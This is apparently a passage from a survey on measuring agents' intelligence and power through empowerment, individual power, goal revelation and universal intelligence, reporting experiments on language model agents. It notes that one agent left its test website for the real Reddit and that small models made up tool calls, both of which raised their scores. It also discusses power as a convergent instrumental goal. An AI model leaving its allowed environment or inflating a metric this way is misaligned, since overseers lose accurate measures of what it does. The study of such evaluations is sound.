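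Sampling works less well for agents with a great deal of control. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound from N samples that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution cannot exceed about 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a stricter limit of log₂ N bits, so a million samples can guarantee at most 20 bits. An agent that controls 50 of the kitchen's two-valued features has 50 bits of empowerment, and showing this would take at least 2⁵⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁵. Estimators that assume some structure, such as lamps that work independently, can use fewer samples, but they are wrong if the assumption fails.

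### A version for language model agents

To compare agents instead of situations, one can drop the maximum and use the actions each agent actually takes. This gives a lower bound on full empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it on-policy empowerment, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) calls it effective empowerment. An agent scores highly if its actions lead to varied states and each action has a predictable result.

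Song and colleagues developed a way to estimate effective empowerment for agents that read and write text. They call it EELMA, for Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. For an agent with policy π, they define

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[\, I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\,\big]$$

where s_* is a state some random number of steps ahead. The chance of looking k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γ^k, so nearer states count for more. The average runs over the states that the agent encounters.

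Effective empowerment is far from a state count, even in a deterministic world, because it measures the information in one action, while the original definition of empowerment covers a whole sequence. An agent that makes twenty choices in a row between two options, with each combination leading to a different state, can reach about a million states and has 20 bits of empowerment. Its effective empowerment is at most 1 bit, because each action is a choice between two options. Effective empowerment is also zero for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, such as the expert who always takes the shortest route to 2222.

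Song and colleagues therefore gave their agents many different goals, without giving those goals to the estimator. They expected the score to reflect ability because of a theorem they adapted from earlier work on assisting people. Under the theorem's assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on an agent's average reward. These assumptions include that rewards are spread uniformly over all states and that the agent takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. Real tasks may not satisfy either, so experiments are needed to test whether the score predicts success.

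The estimator works in four steps:

1. Record the agent at work, and draw triples that consist of an observation, the action that followed and a later observation from the same run.
2. Convert each text into an embedding, a short list of numbers, with a language model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Song and colleagues reduce each text to 32 numbers.
3. Train a network to match each observation and action with the later observation that really followed, out of the 256 in a batch. Train another to do the same from the observation alone.
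4. Subtract the second network's score for the true match from the first network's, and average the difference over all the triples.

If knowing the action makes it much easier to pick out what happened next, the action mattered. In symbols, with φ for the present and ψ for the future, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o_t, a_t)^{\top}\psi(o_*) - \phi(o_t)^{\top}\psi(o_*)\big]$$

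Each score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the later observation is than usual, plus a leftover term. The leftover terms vanish if the batch is infinitely large and training is perfect. With real batches they may not cancel, which biases the estimate by an unknown amount. Each training objective is a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. It can also be negative, though true mutual information never is.

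Batch size matters too. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a contrastive objective of this kind cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. This limit doesn't affect Song and colleagues' experiments, where all reported averages are below 1 bit. The candidates must also be typical of all later observations. Otherwise, according to *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), the objective is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. EELMA draws the false candidates at random from other runs, which should come close to meeting this condition.

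### Results in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in text versions of the Tower of Hanoi and Gridworld, a small grid with boxes. They compared its estimates with values calculated directly from how often each action led to each state. The rank correlation across states ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The direct values are also approximate, because they come from a limited number of recorded runs. In Gridworld, an agent shut in by fixed boxes scored low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could move the boxes scored highest.

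Direct counting fails when the same state appears in different words. A program that treats every sentence as a new state may see only one action in each of its "states", and then it cannot tell whether another action would have led elsewhere. To test this, Song and colleagues had a small language model rewrite the observations. One rewritten sentence about the Tower of Hanoi reports that "Peg C stands bare". They measured the typical error in each state's score as a root mean square, in bits:

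| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| Direct counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |

On these figures, EELMA is at least as accurate with varied wording as with fixed wording. But in an appendix, its average estimate for the Tower of Hanoi with varied wording was 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the true average of 0.295. A root mean square error cannot be smaller than the gap between two averages over the same states, so the appendix must use different data or weight the states differently. Song and colleagues conclude there that the method handles varied wording only partially, and less well in the Tower of Hanoi. Some of the rewording was poor. For example, the disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 became "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

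The scores also tracked changes in the agents. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered average empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and reward also fell. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised the Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models did not.

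The other models in the games were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On realistic tasks, Song and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The newest of these models, o3, came out in April 2025. Agents in late 2026 are far more capable, so it is unknown whether the results hold for them.

### Results on websites and in customer service

WebArena is a set of tasks on working copies of websites, such as finding the price range of a printer in an online shop. Song and colleagues compared each model's empowerment with its mean discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing in fewer steps. They report correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four domains (GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin). They had four models, and a rank correlation across four untied pairs can take only certain values, such as 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so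 the reported figures must rest on more than one point per model or on another formula.

The paper lists these values for the three OpenAI models, with empowerment in bits followed by reward:

| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.51; 0.063 | 0.42; 0.032 | 0.38; 0.035 |
| Reddit | 0.71; 0.054 | 0.42; 0.015 | 0.39; 0.032 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.46; 0.069 | 0.36; 0.046 | 0.36; 0.060 |
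| Shopping | 0.69; 0.066 | 0.50; 0.070 | 0.55; 0.059 |

GPT-4o stands out on both measures in the first three domains, which accounts for much of the agreement. The empowerment scores do not separate the other two models well. Over all four domains, o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks, GPT-4o 92 and GPT-4o-mini 71, but o3's average empowerment was 0.42 bits, the same as GPT-4o-mini's and well below GPT-4o's 0.59. Part of the reason is that o3 usually took more steps, which lowers both its empowerment and its discounted reward. Still, someone using empowerment to find the agent that completed the most tasks would have picked GPT-4o instead of o3.

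The other benchmark, τ-bench, has agents handle customer requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline domain, the models scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, respectively. Their rewards followed the same order, but with three models this would happen by chance one time in six.

Song and colleagues also pooled the domains and compared empowerment with simpler measures that need no goals either. These are the rank correlations with discounted reward:

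| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of the states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of the actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| State coverage | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that were new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment had the strongest correlation with reward on both benchmarks. State coverage, the measure closest to a plain count of states, had almost no relation to reward on WebArena. But the evidence for empowerment is thin, because the share of new states correlated nearly as strongly on τ-bench, and a correlation as strong as empowerment's would turn up by chance about one time in seven on either benchmark, even if all the points were independent.

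Estimating empowerment takes modest extra computation, and most of the work is in recording the agents. Training the estimator for the games took about four hours on one A100 GPU. With the largest open model, 1,600 runs of Gridworld took about 24 hours on four A100s, and 800 runs of the Tower of Hanoi took about 12. On WebArena, estimating empowerment added about 5% to the cost of running the agents, and the estimates stabilized with roughly half the data.

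### Where the scores misled

In the Shopping domain, empowerment had no clear relation to reward. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment, but GPT-4o-mini earned slightly more reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already navigate the site well enough and failed because they reasoned badly about prices. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the tasks, since an agent can open every product page and still give the wrong price range.

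On the Reddit test site, Qwen2.5-32B earned little reward but scored about as high on the measure as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the test site for other pages, mostly on the real Reddit. Those visits made its actions look influential, and in a sense they were, because the agent did bring about many different states. The testers had assumed that only states of the test site would count, but the measure did not exclude others.

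In the retail domain of τ-bench, the ranking was reversed, with smaller models scoring higher. All three models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller ones made up tool calls, and each invalid call produced its own error message. The messages varied and depended closely on the action, as the measure requires, but producing them achieved nothing useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that high empowerment need not help with any goal a person might have.

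The method worked better at picking out important moments within a run. Song and colleagues changed the Shopping Admin site so that agents had to find a password and log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The difference was not statistically significant for usernames, so most of the evidence came from passwords. A monitor could use such jumps to flag when an agent gains access to something, without needing a list of those moments.

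### What takes the place of the list

EELMA can score an agent on websites whose states nobody could list, so in that sense it avoids enumeration. But the choice of runs and embedding determines much of what a list of states would have.

The runs depend on the goals that testers give the agent. If every run gives the expert at 0000 the goal 2222, its first move is always the same and carries no information. If half the runs have the goal 1111 instead, the first move shows which goal the expert is pursuing and carries up to 1 bit, even though the expert is no more skilled. For WebArena, Song and colleagues had a language model write additional tasks to produce enough runs, so the scores depended partly on which website tasks the model generated. The recordings contain no evidence of abilities that none of the tasks require.

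The embedding determines which texts count as describing the same state. In tests on reworded Gridworld observations, the error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits with three language encoders. With one encoder, the error was 0.107 bits when Song and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and 0.056 bits when they adjusted it slightly. Training collapsed when they retrained all or part of it. They could measure these errors by comparing their estimates with direct counts, which are possible in Gridworld because it is small, but not on a real website.

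As of December 2026, no other group seems to have repeated the experiments with language models. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside test. It adapted EELMA to simulated robots as a baseline for its own method. The empowerment maps that appear to come from this baseline were reasonable but noisy, and showed only the coarser trends. Garg and colleagues also judged their own method by eye, because exact values can't be obtained in continuous worlds.

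Garg and colleagues' method goes back to full empowerment. It learns 50 skills, each a way of behaving, from recordings of unknown origin, and adjusts them until they lead to futures that are as easy to tell apart as possible. The score is the mutual information between the choice of skill and the later state, so it cannot exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. They argue that an agent's effective empowerment can be a very weak lower limit on what is possible. This matters for their goal of finding places worth exploring, but less for comparing agents, because a comparison should also show the difference between what is possible and what an agent does.

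Their method also depends on the recordings. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot could walk up to a ball and push it, and empowerment should be highest next to the ball. In one set of recordings, the robot nearly always dribbled the ball when close to it. When Garg and colleagues made the learned skills stay closer to this recorded behaviour, the map showed low empowerment exactly where the ball was. With recordings in which the robot did many different things near the ball, the method worked over a much wider range of settings.

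## Scoring goals attained instead of states reached

Empowerment counts every effect an agent controls, which is why the small models that invented tool calls scored well for producing varied error messages. Testers can avoid this by naming some goals, asking the agent to pursue each one, and recording how often it succeeds. A goal is a set of states, and the agent attains it by reaching any one of them. In the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, for example, the goal "the largest disk is on the right peg" contains 27 states.

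Scoring goals instead of states makes testing much shorter. Testers could never try every state of the kitchen with 100 two-valued features, but if they care about only twenty goals, such as a boiled egg or a clean sink, they can try each one a hundred times in 2,000 trials. They don't have to list every state in which the sink is clean, only recognise one when they see it. Arrangements of sand affect the score only if a goal involves sand. However, the testers have to choose the goals.

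### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a score of this kind, which they call individual power. They wanted to measure how much a person can achieve, so that an AI system could protect or increase it without knowing what the person actually wants. They first assign each goal $g$ an attainment value in the present state $s$:

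$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state when the person pursues $g$, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The value is 0 if the episode ends before the person attains the goal. Without the discount, $C_g$ is simply the attainment probability. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to attain in ten steps has a value of 0.90. Individual power combines the values for all the goals:

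$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1. If someone can attain k goals immediately and for certain, and has no chance of attaining the others, their power is log₂ k whatever the exponent. Counting reachable states is therefore a special case. If every state is a separate goal and success is all or nothing, individual power without the discount is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

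Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from axioms. Power may depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and it must rise whenever any goal becomes more attainable. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher. Adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining must change nothing. These axioms imply that one can rank situations by applying the same function to every attainment value and adding up the results.

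The next axiom, reliability preference, determines how that function curves by requiring power to rise when some attainment moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A person with a 90% chance at one goal and a 10% chance at another would gain power if the chances became 100% and 0%. Squaring has this effect, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and 1² + 0² = 1. Only functions of the form $C^\zeta$ also satisfy another axiom, that delaying all goals equally must not change the ranking. Finally, power must add up across unrelated games. Someone who can attain any of 4 goals in one game and any of 8 in another can attain 32 pairs of goals, and the logarithm turns 4 × 8 = 32 into 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

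The axioms don't determine the size of the exponent, ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. If there are k outcomes and each is a goal, a person who can bring about any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power. If chance alone picks the outcome, with probability 1/k for each, the person has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is the negative of the first value only when ζ = 2. But symmetry is a weak reason to value reliability by exactly this amount.

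### Two players under two exponents

The exponent matters most when a broad but unreliable agent is compared with a narrow but reliable one. In the Tower of Hanoi example, the clumsy player knows every route but fumbles one move in ten, while the careful player rarely fumbles but never moves the largest disk. Assume that each of the 81 arrangements is a goal, with no discount for delay.

| Exponent | Clumsy player | Careful player |
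|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.98 bits | 4.69 bits |
| 2 | 3.95 bits | 4.62 bits |

The order changes at an exponent of about 1.27. The axioms exclude an exponent of exactly 1, but they allow 1.1, which also puts the clumsy player ahead. Individual power doesn't jump the way a count with a threshold does, but testers still have to decide how much weight to give reliability.

The choice of goals can also reverse the order. Suppose the exponent stays at 2 but three goals replace the 81: the largest disk on the left, middle or right peg. The disk starts on the left, so both players have already attained the first goal. The careful player cannot attain the other two, so its power is zero bits. The clumsy player needs eight moves to attain either of them and succeeds 43% of the time, which gives it 0.45 bits.

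### From a person's power to an agent's intelligence

The formula requires only the agent's behaviour when it pursues each goal, so it applies to a robot or a program as well as to a person. It also takes account of what the agent knows, which empowerment does not. When faulty wiring flips each of the ten lamps nine times in ten, an agent has the same empowerment whether or not it knows about the wiring. With an exponent of 2 and each setting as a goal, an agent that knows has 7 bits of individual power and one that doesn't has −56. (Power can be negative here because the goals concern only the final setting. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, which keeps power at zero or above.)

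Having more options can even lower the score. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses among k options and picks the intended one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, where β measures how rational the person is. With β = 3 and an exponent of 2, power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options. With 100 options it falls to 1.5 bits, because the person picks the wrong one more often. A measure that counts possible outcomes would instead rise from 19 to 100.

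Other features of individual power suit its original purpose better than they suit a measure of intelligence. A person's power should include money, tools and helpful robots, so testers who want to compare minds would have to give all agents the same body, resources and starting state. Heitzig and Potham also assume a model that predicts what the person would do for each goal, but testers would have to find this out by experiment. With few trials, squaring the observed success rates tends to overstate the scores of unreliable agents. If the true chance of success is 10%, its square is 0.01, but the square of the success rate observed in ten trials averages 0.019.

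Two of the axioms are also less convincing for a measure of general intelligence. Under reliability preference, an agent can improve its score by giving up on a hard goal to perfect an easy one. The other axiom makes power independent of which goals are attainable, so an agent that can only boil an egg scores the same as one that can only cook a banquet.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the set of goals can distort the result. It may contain many variations of one goal and few of another, or some goals may be much broader than others. If the set held a thousand goals so broad that all were met without any action, a stone would score almost 10 bits. Their alternative is to make every state a goal, which avoids having to choose goals but requires a list of states again. If only one route leads to each state, a program can then calculate power without handling each goal separately, but it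 still has to visit every state.

### Attaining goals, revealing them and having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how individual power is related to empowerment. Between the two they placed a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the amount an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens:

$$\text{Rev}(s) = I(G; \xi \mid s)$$

G is the agent's goal, drawn at random from N candidates, and ξ (xi) is the path of states that follows. If the goals are equally likely and each leads to a different path, revelation is log₂ N bits. If the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, revelation is zero. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, revelation is at most 1 bit.

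For equally likely goals that don't overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that

$$B(s) \le \text{Rev}(s) \le I(A \to \xi \mid s) \le \mathcal{E}(s)$$

The proof of the first inequality uses an observer who guesses that the agent wanted whichever goal it attained. The more often the agent succeeds, the more often this guess is right, so frequent success guarantees some revelation. B is the guaranteed amount, and it rises with individual power except over a range of low scores, where it is zero. If there are two goals and the agent attains each one 90% of the time when it wants it, B is 0.53 bits.

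The third quantity is the information that passes from the agent's actions to the path. Revelation cannot exceed it because the goal affects the world only through the actions. Empowerment, $\mathcal{E}$, is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of acting, so it is at least as large. An agent that reliably attains many different goals must therefore have substantial empowerment, but the reverse is not true.

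In the first counterexample, a person has four goals and three steps, and a robot decides whether the controls for the goals work or seven unrelated switches do. If the switches work, the person can flip one or none at each step. This gives 8³ = 512 paths and 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't attain any goal. If the controls work, the person can attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing. This gives only 13 paths and 3.7 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximised either empowerment or the number of possible final states (64 with the switches, 5 with the controls) would leave the person with the switches.

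The switches are useless only relative to the chosen goals. If the 64 switch settings were goals too, the person could attain 64 of the 68 goals with the switches working, but only 5 with the other controls. The example makes the objection about irrelevant states precise, but someone still has to decide which states are irrelevant.

In the second counterexample, a person has two goals and, 90% of the time, attains whichever one they pursue. The rest of the time they fail in a way that gives no clue to the goal, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Someone then swaps the controls, so that each produces the other's result. The person never attains the goal they pursue, but revelation is still 0.9 bits, since an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal as well as before. An AI system that maximised revelation would therefore rate the working and swapped controls equally.

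Both counterexamples are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the agent chose among eight actions, each with five possible outcomes of random probability. Each outcome was a goal, and the agent always took the best action for the goal it had. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the guaranteed minimum B 0.27.

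Empowerment and revelation ranked the same state first out of 50 in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and B did so in 41.8%. Random picks would match 2% of the time. Many of the disagreements were slight. On average, the state with the highest B had higher revelation than 96% of the states in its environment. Agreement was weaker in larger environments. The average rank correlation between empowerment and revelation, measured with Kendall's coefficient instead of Spearman's, fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

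The measures may agree much less in real environments, because the simulations had no irrelevant switches or swapped controls. The simulations also compared situations for a perfectly rational agent, so they don't show how often the measures would rank two agents differently.

For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another minimum for revelation, which testers can calculate from records of an agent's runs. It compares how often the agent attains the goal it pursues with the share of all goals that an average run satisfies. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and an average run satisfies 20% of the goals, revelation is at least 0.55 bits. If the two figures are equal, the minimum is zero. Testers could use this minimum to detect the stone, which attains all of its goals but would do so whichever one it was supposed to pursue.

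### What success at deep goals shows

An agent could memorise what to do for each goal on a test, and its score would then be a poor guide to how it would handle other goals. However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at enough goals with many steps must have accurate information about how its environment works.

Their goals are sequences of subgoals. A subgoal names certain states or actions and specifies whether they must occur now, at the next step or at any later time. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues define a bounded goal-conditioned agent by its failure rate δ and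 a maximum depth n. For every goal ψ (psi) up to that depth, it satisfies

$$P(\text{the agent attains } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_\pi P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ attains } \psi)$$

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy attains a goal half the time, the agent must attain it at least 45% of the time. This is fairer than a plain success rate because the agent is not penalized when a goal is hard for every agent. But testers can measure δ only if they know how well the best policy would do, and finding that out can be as hard as any planning problem.

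The theorem concerns the transition probabilities, such as the probability P that a robot's gripper picks up a disk when it tries. From the agent's choice of actions for different goals, one can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The testers offer the agent bets. The robot can press a red button, which wins if at most 60 of its next 100 attempts to grip succeed, or a blue button, which wins if more than 60 do. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. The testers repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 60 and note where the robot switches buttons. If it switches at about 90, the gripper works about 90% of the time.

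For a gripper that works 90% of the time and a robot with a failure rate of 10%, the theorem gives these limits:

| Maximum depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.14 |
| 101 | 0.045 |
| 1,001 | 0.014 |

Reducing the error to a tenth of its size requires about a hundred times the depth. The failure rate matters less. At depth 101, raising it from 10% to 50% increases the limit only from 0.045 to 0.06.

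At depth 1 the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals about the next step without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely.

A small family of goals can therefore be informative if the goals are deep. The proof uses only n goals to estimate one probability, while the total number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A family of next-step goals cannot show that an agent can predict its environment, however many goals it contains. Even deep goals show little about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the error at depth 101 can be 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Bets about the gripper also don't test whether the robot understands stairs.

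Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimated probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, with the error falling roughly as one over the square root of the depth. An agent that fails completely at a few goals may therefore still reveal much about what it has learned, at least in an environment this small.

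The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random and can see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For agents that may act at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin wins half of the bets, so its failure rate on them is never above one half, even if it knows nothing about the gripper. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must handle.

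Richens and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover environments with irreversible changes, such as breaking an egg. The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, since a huge lookup table with the right button for every bet would also pass.

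### Drawing goals from a probability distribution

The short paper from the Agency Challenge, *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, proposes a way to weight goals instead of simply listing them. A utility function U gives every state a number, so that a near miss can earn almost full marks. Each U has a probability p(U) of being what someone turns out to want. The score is the average result when the agent pursues each U in turn:

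$$\text{score} = \sum_U p(U)\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{the agent pursues } U\,]$$

The million new ways to suffer then add nothing, because the utility functions that favour them have a probability close to zero.

This is different from maximising the average of all the utility functions. Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and values the right drink at 1, the wrong one at 0 and water at 0.6. A host who maximises the average before knowing the guest's choice serves water and achieves 0.6, while a host who can make either drink and waits for the guest to choose achieves 1. In the paper's version of Sokoban, each box must end up on a target of the same colour, but some boxes hide their colour for the first two steps. A trained agent waited for the colour to appear instead of pushing a box into a place where it would be stuck.

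The scores depend heavily on the probabilities, as the paper's other Sokoban example shows. In it, a helper pushes a box either into a large room or into a corridor. Suppose the room has 8 squares and the corridor has 3, and each utility function awards 1 point for one particular square and nothing for the others. If all 11 squares are equally likely to be the target, the room scores 8/11 and the corridor 3/11, so the helper chooses the room, the same mistake it would make by counting states. It chooses the corridor only if it thinks the person is more likely than not to want the box there. Marked targets in the corridor would be good evidence of that, but they affect the scores only if p takes them into account.

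*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* leaves open who should set the probabilities. For now, it recommends a very diverse set of utility functions with probabilities closer to uniform, perhaps submitted by many people as programs that anyone can run. In the Sokoban example, uniform probabilities over single squares would again amount to counting reachable squares. The utility functions also need a common scale, or one with values in the millions would dominate the score. Individual power avoids this problem because attainment values always lie between 0 and 1.

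The agent could also choose the goals itself. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, holds that general intelligence requires broad coverage of possible goals and asks how an agent should pick its next goal. An agent that sets its own goals could deceive itself by deciding that every state is a success. Gershman suggests that agents should seek results better than they expected, so that a goal loses its appeal once they know how to attain it. This may help an agent keep learning, but two agents that set their own goals would in effect be taking different tests.

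### Goals that almost any agent would pursue

Taylor defines intelligence as the tendency to achieve convergent instrumental goals. This definition replaces the probability distribution with a short list of goals such as energy, resources and survival. A commenter objected that it measures intelligence rather than defining it. Instrumental goals matter in games with many turns, where an agent can use gains from one turn in the next, but an agent can also be intelligent in a game with only one turn. Taylor replied that the most important tasks, such as inventing new technology, take many turns, but conceded that answering a maths question may take only one. Scoring such answers by accuracy would bring back the original problem, since a system that gave wrong answers on purpose would seem unintelligent.

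Taylor also described cases in which an agent's final goal affects its score. A very impatient agent won't spend time gathering energy, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible will fail at almost every instrumental goal. Other goals could raise the score by luck. For example, an agent that believes in Newton's physics might want to build arrangements of matter that happen to be working quantum computers, and so gain a powerful tool without understanding it. The definition was meant to separate intelligence from what an agent wants, but it doesn't fully do so in these cases.

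Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees to study instrumental convergence. He represents an agent's final goals as a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and counts an option as convergently useful if most such agents would choose it. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal to some extent, but proves that no convergent goal, including power, can be used to rank all of an agent's options without information about its final goals.

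The same difficulty arises when testers compare agents. Suppose one agent gathers 100 units of energy and 10 of money, while another gathers 40 of energy and 30 of money. The first is ahead only if a unit of money is worth less than 3 units of energy. That exchange rate depends on what the agents want to do with their gains, so testers who combine energy and money into one score are again choosing a distribution over final goals.

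Another commenter on Taylor's essay pointed out that two equally capable agents may control quite different parts of the world, and that their abilities increasingly overlap only once both control a great deal. Similarly, Tarsney finds that convergence is a better guide to behaviour when agents have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Taylor's measure should therefore work best for agents that can control almost everything. For weaker agents, the ranking will depend more on which instrumental goals the testers include.

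## Sampling environments and tasks

All the measures so far score an agent in an environment that someone has chosen. A program can do well there by looking up its moves in a table, and then fail everywhere else. Testers can guard against this by putting each agent in many environments it has never seen, but they then have to decide which environments to use and how much each should count.

### One formula for every computable environment

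In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use a mathematical rule to choose environments. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer program could simulate. In each one, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so testers don't have to explain it. Psychologists already test animals this way. But an agent may score badly only because it never worked out what the task was.

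The resulting score is the agent's universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of environments, and V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. E includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

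The environments cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers and continues with 58. Under this weighting, agents that make the simpler guess score higher on average.

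A more intelligent player can still lose in a particular case. In one of the paper's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots them for it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

The measure puts some simple agents in a plausible order. Apart from agents that try to fail, an agent that acts at random scores lowest. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because it can only play chess and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. A learner that remembers the last two steps does better still, for example in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent switches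 between two actions. One that also plans two steps ahead can do well in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn. Climbing gives no reward, but climbing and then sliding down gives more than five times as much as resting for the same two turns.

AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

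### Why nobody can calculate the score

Given enough time, a program can always calculate the state count of a finite environment with a known description. No program can calculate universal intelligence, because none can find the complexity K of every input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write another program, perhaps 10,000 bits long, that searches all possible texts until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and then prints it. But that text would then have a 10,000-bit program, so its complexity could not be above a million bits.

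The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on K, but testers cannot in general show that no shorter program exists. They would also need to test the agent in infinitely many environments, for an unlimited time in each.

Legg and Hutter accept this, and argue that a definition need not also be a practical test. They draw an analogy with randomness: if mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that follows a regular pattern and still passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept properly and then look for better tests. The same reasoning would support defining intelligence by the number of reachable states, even in environments where nobody can find that number.

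### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and argue that the choice of machine matters little. If a short translation program lets one machine run another's programs, switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. That change is small relative to K for very complex environments, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

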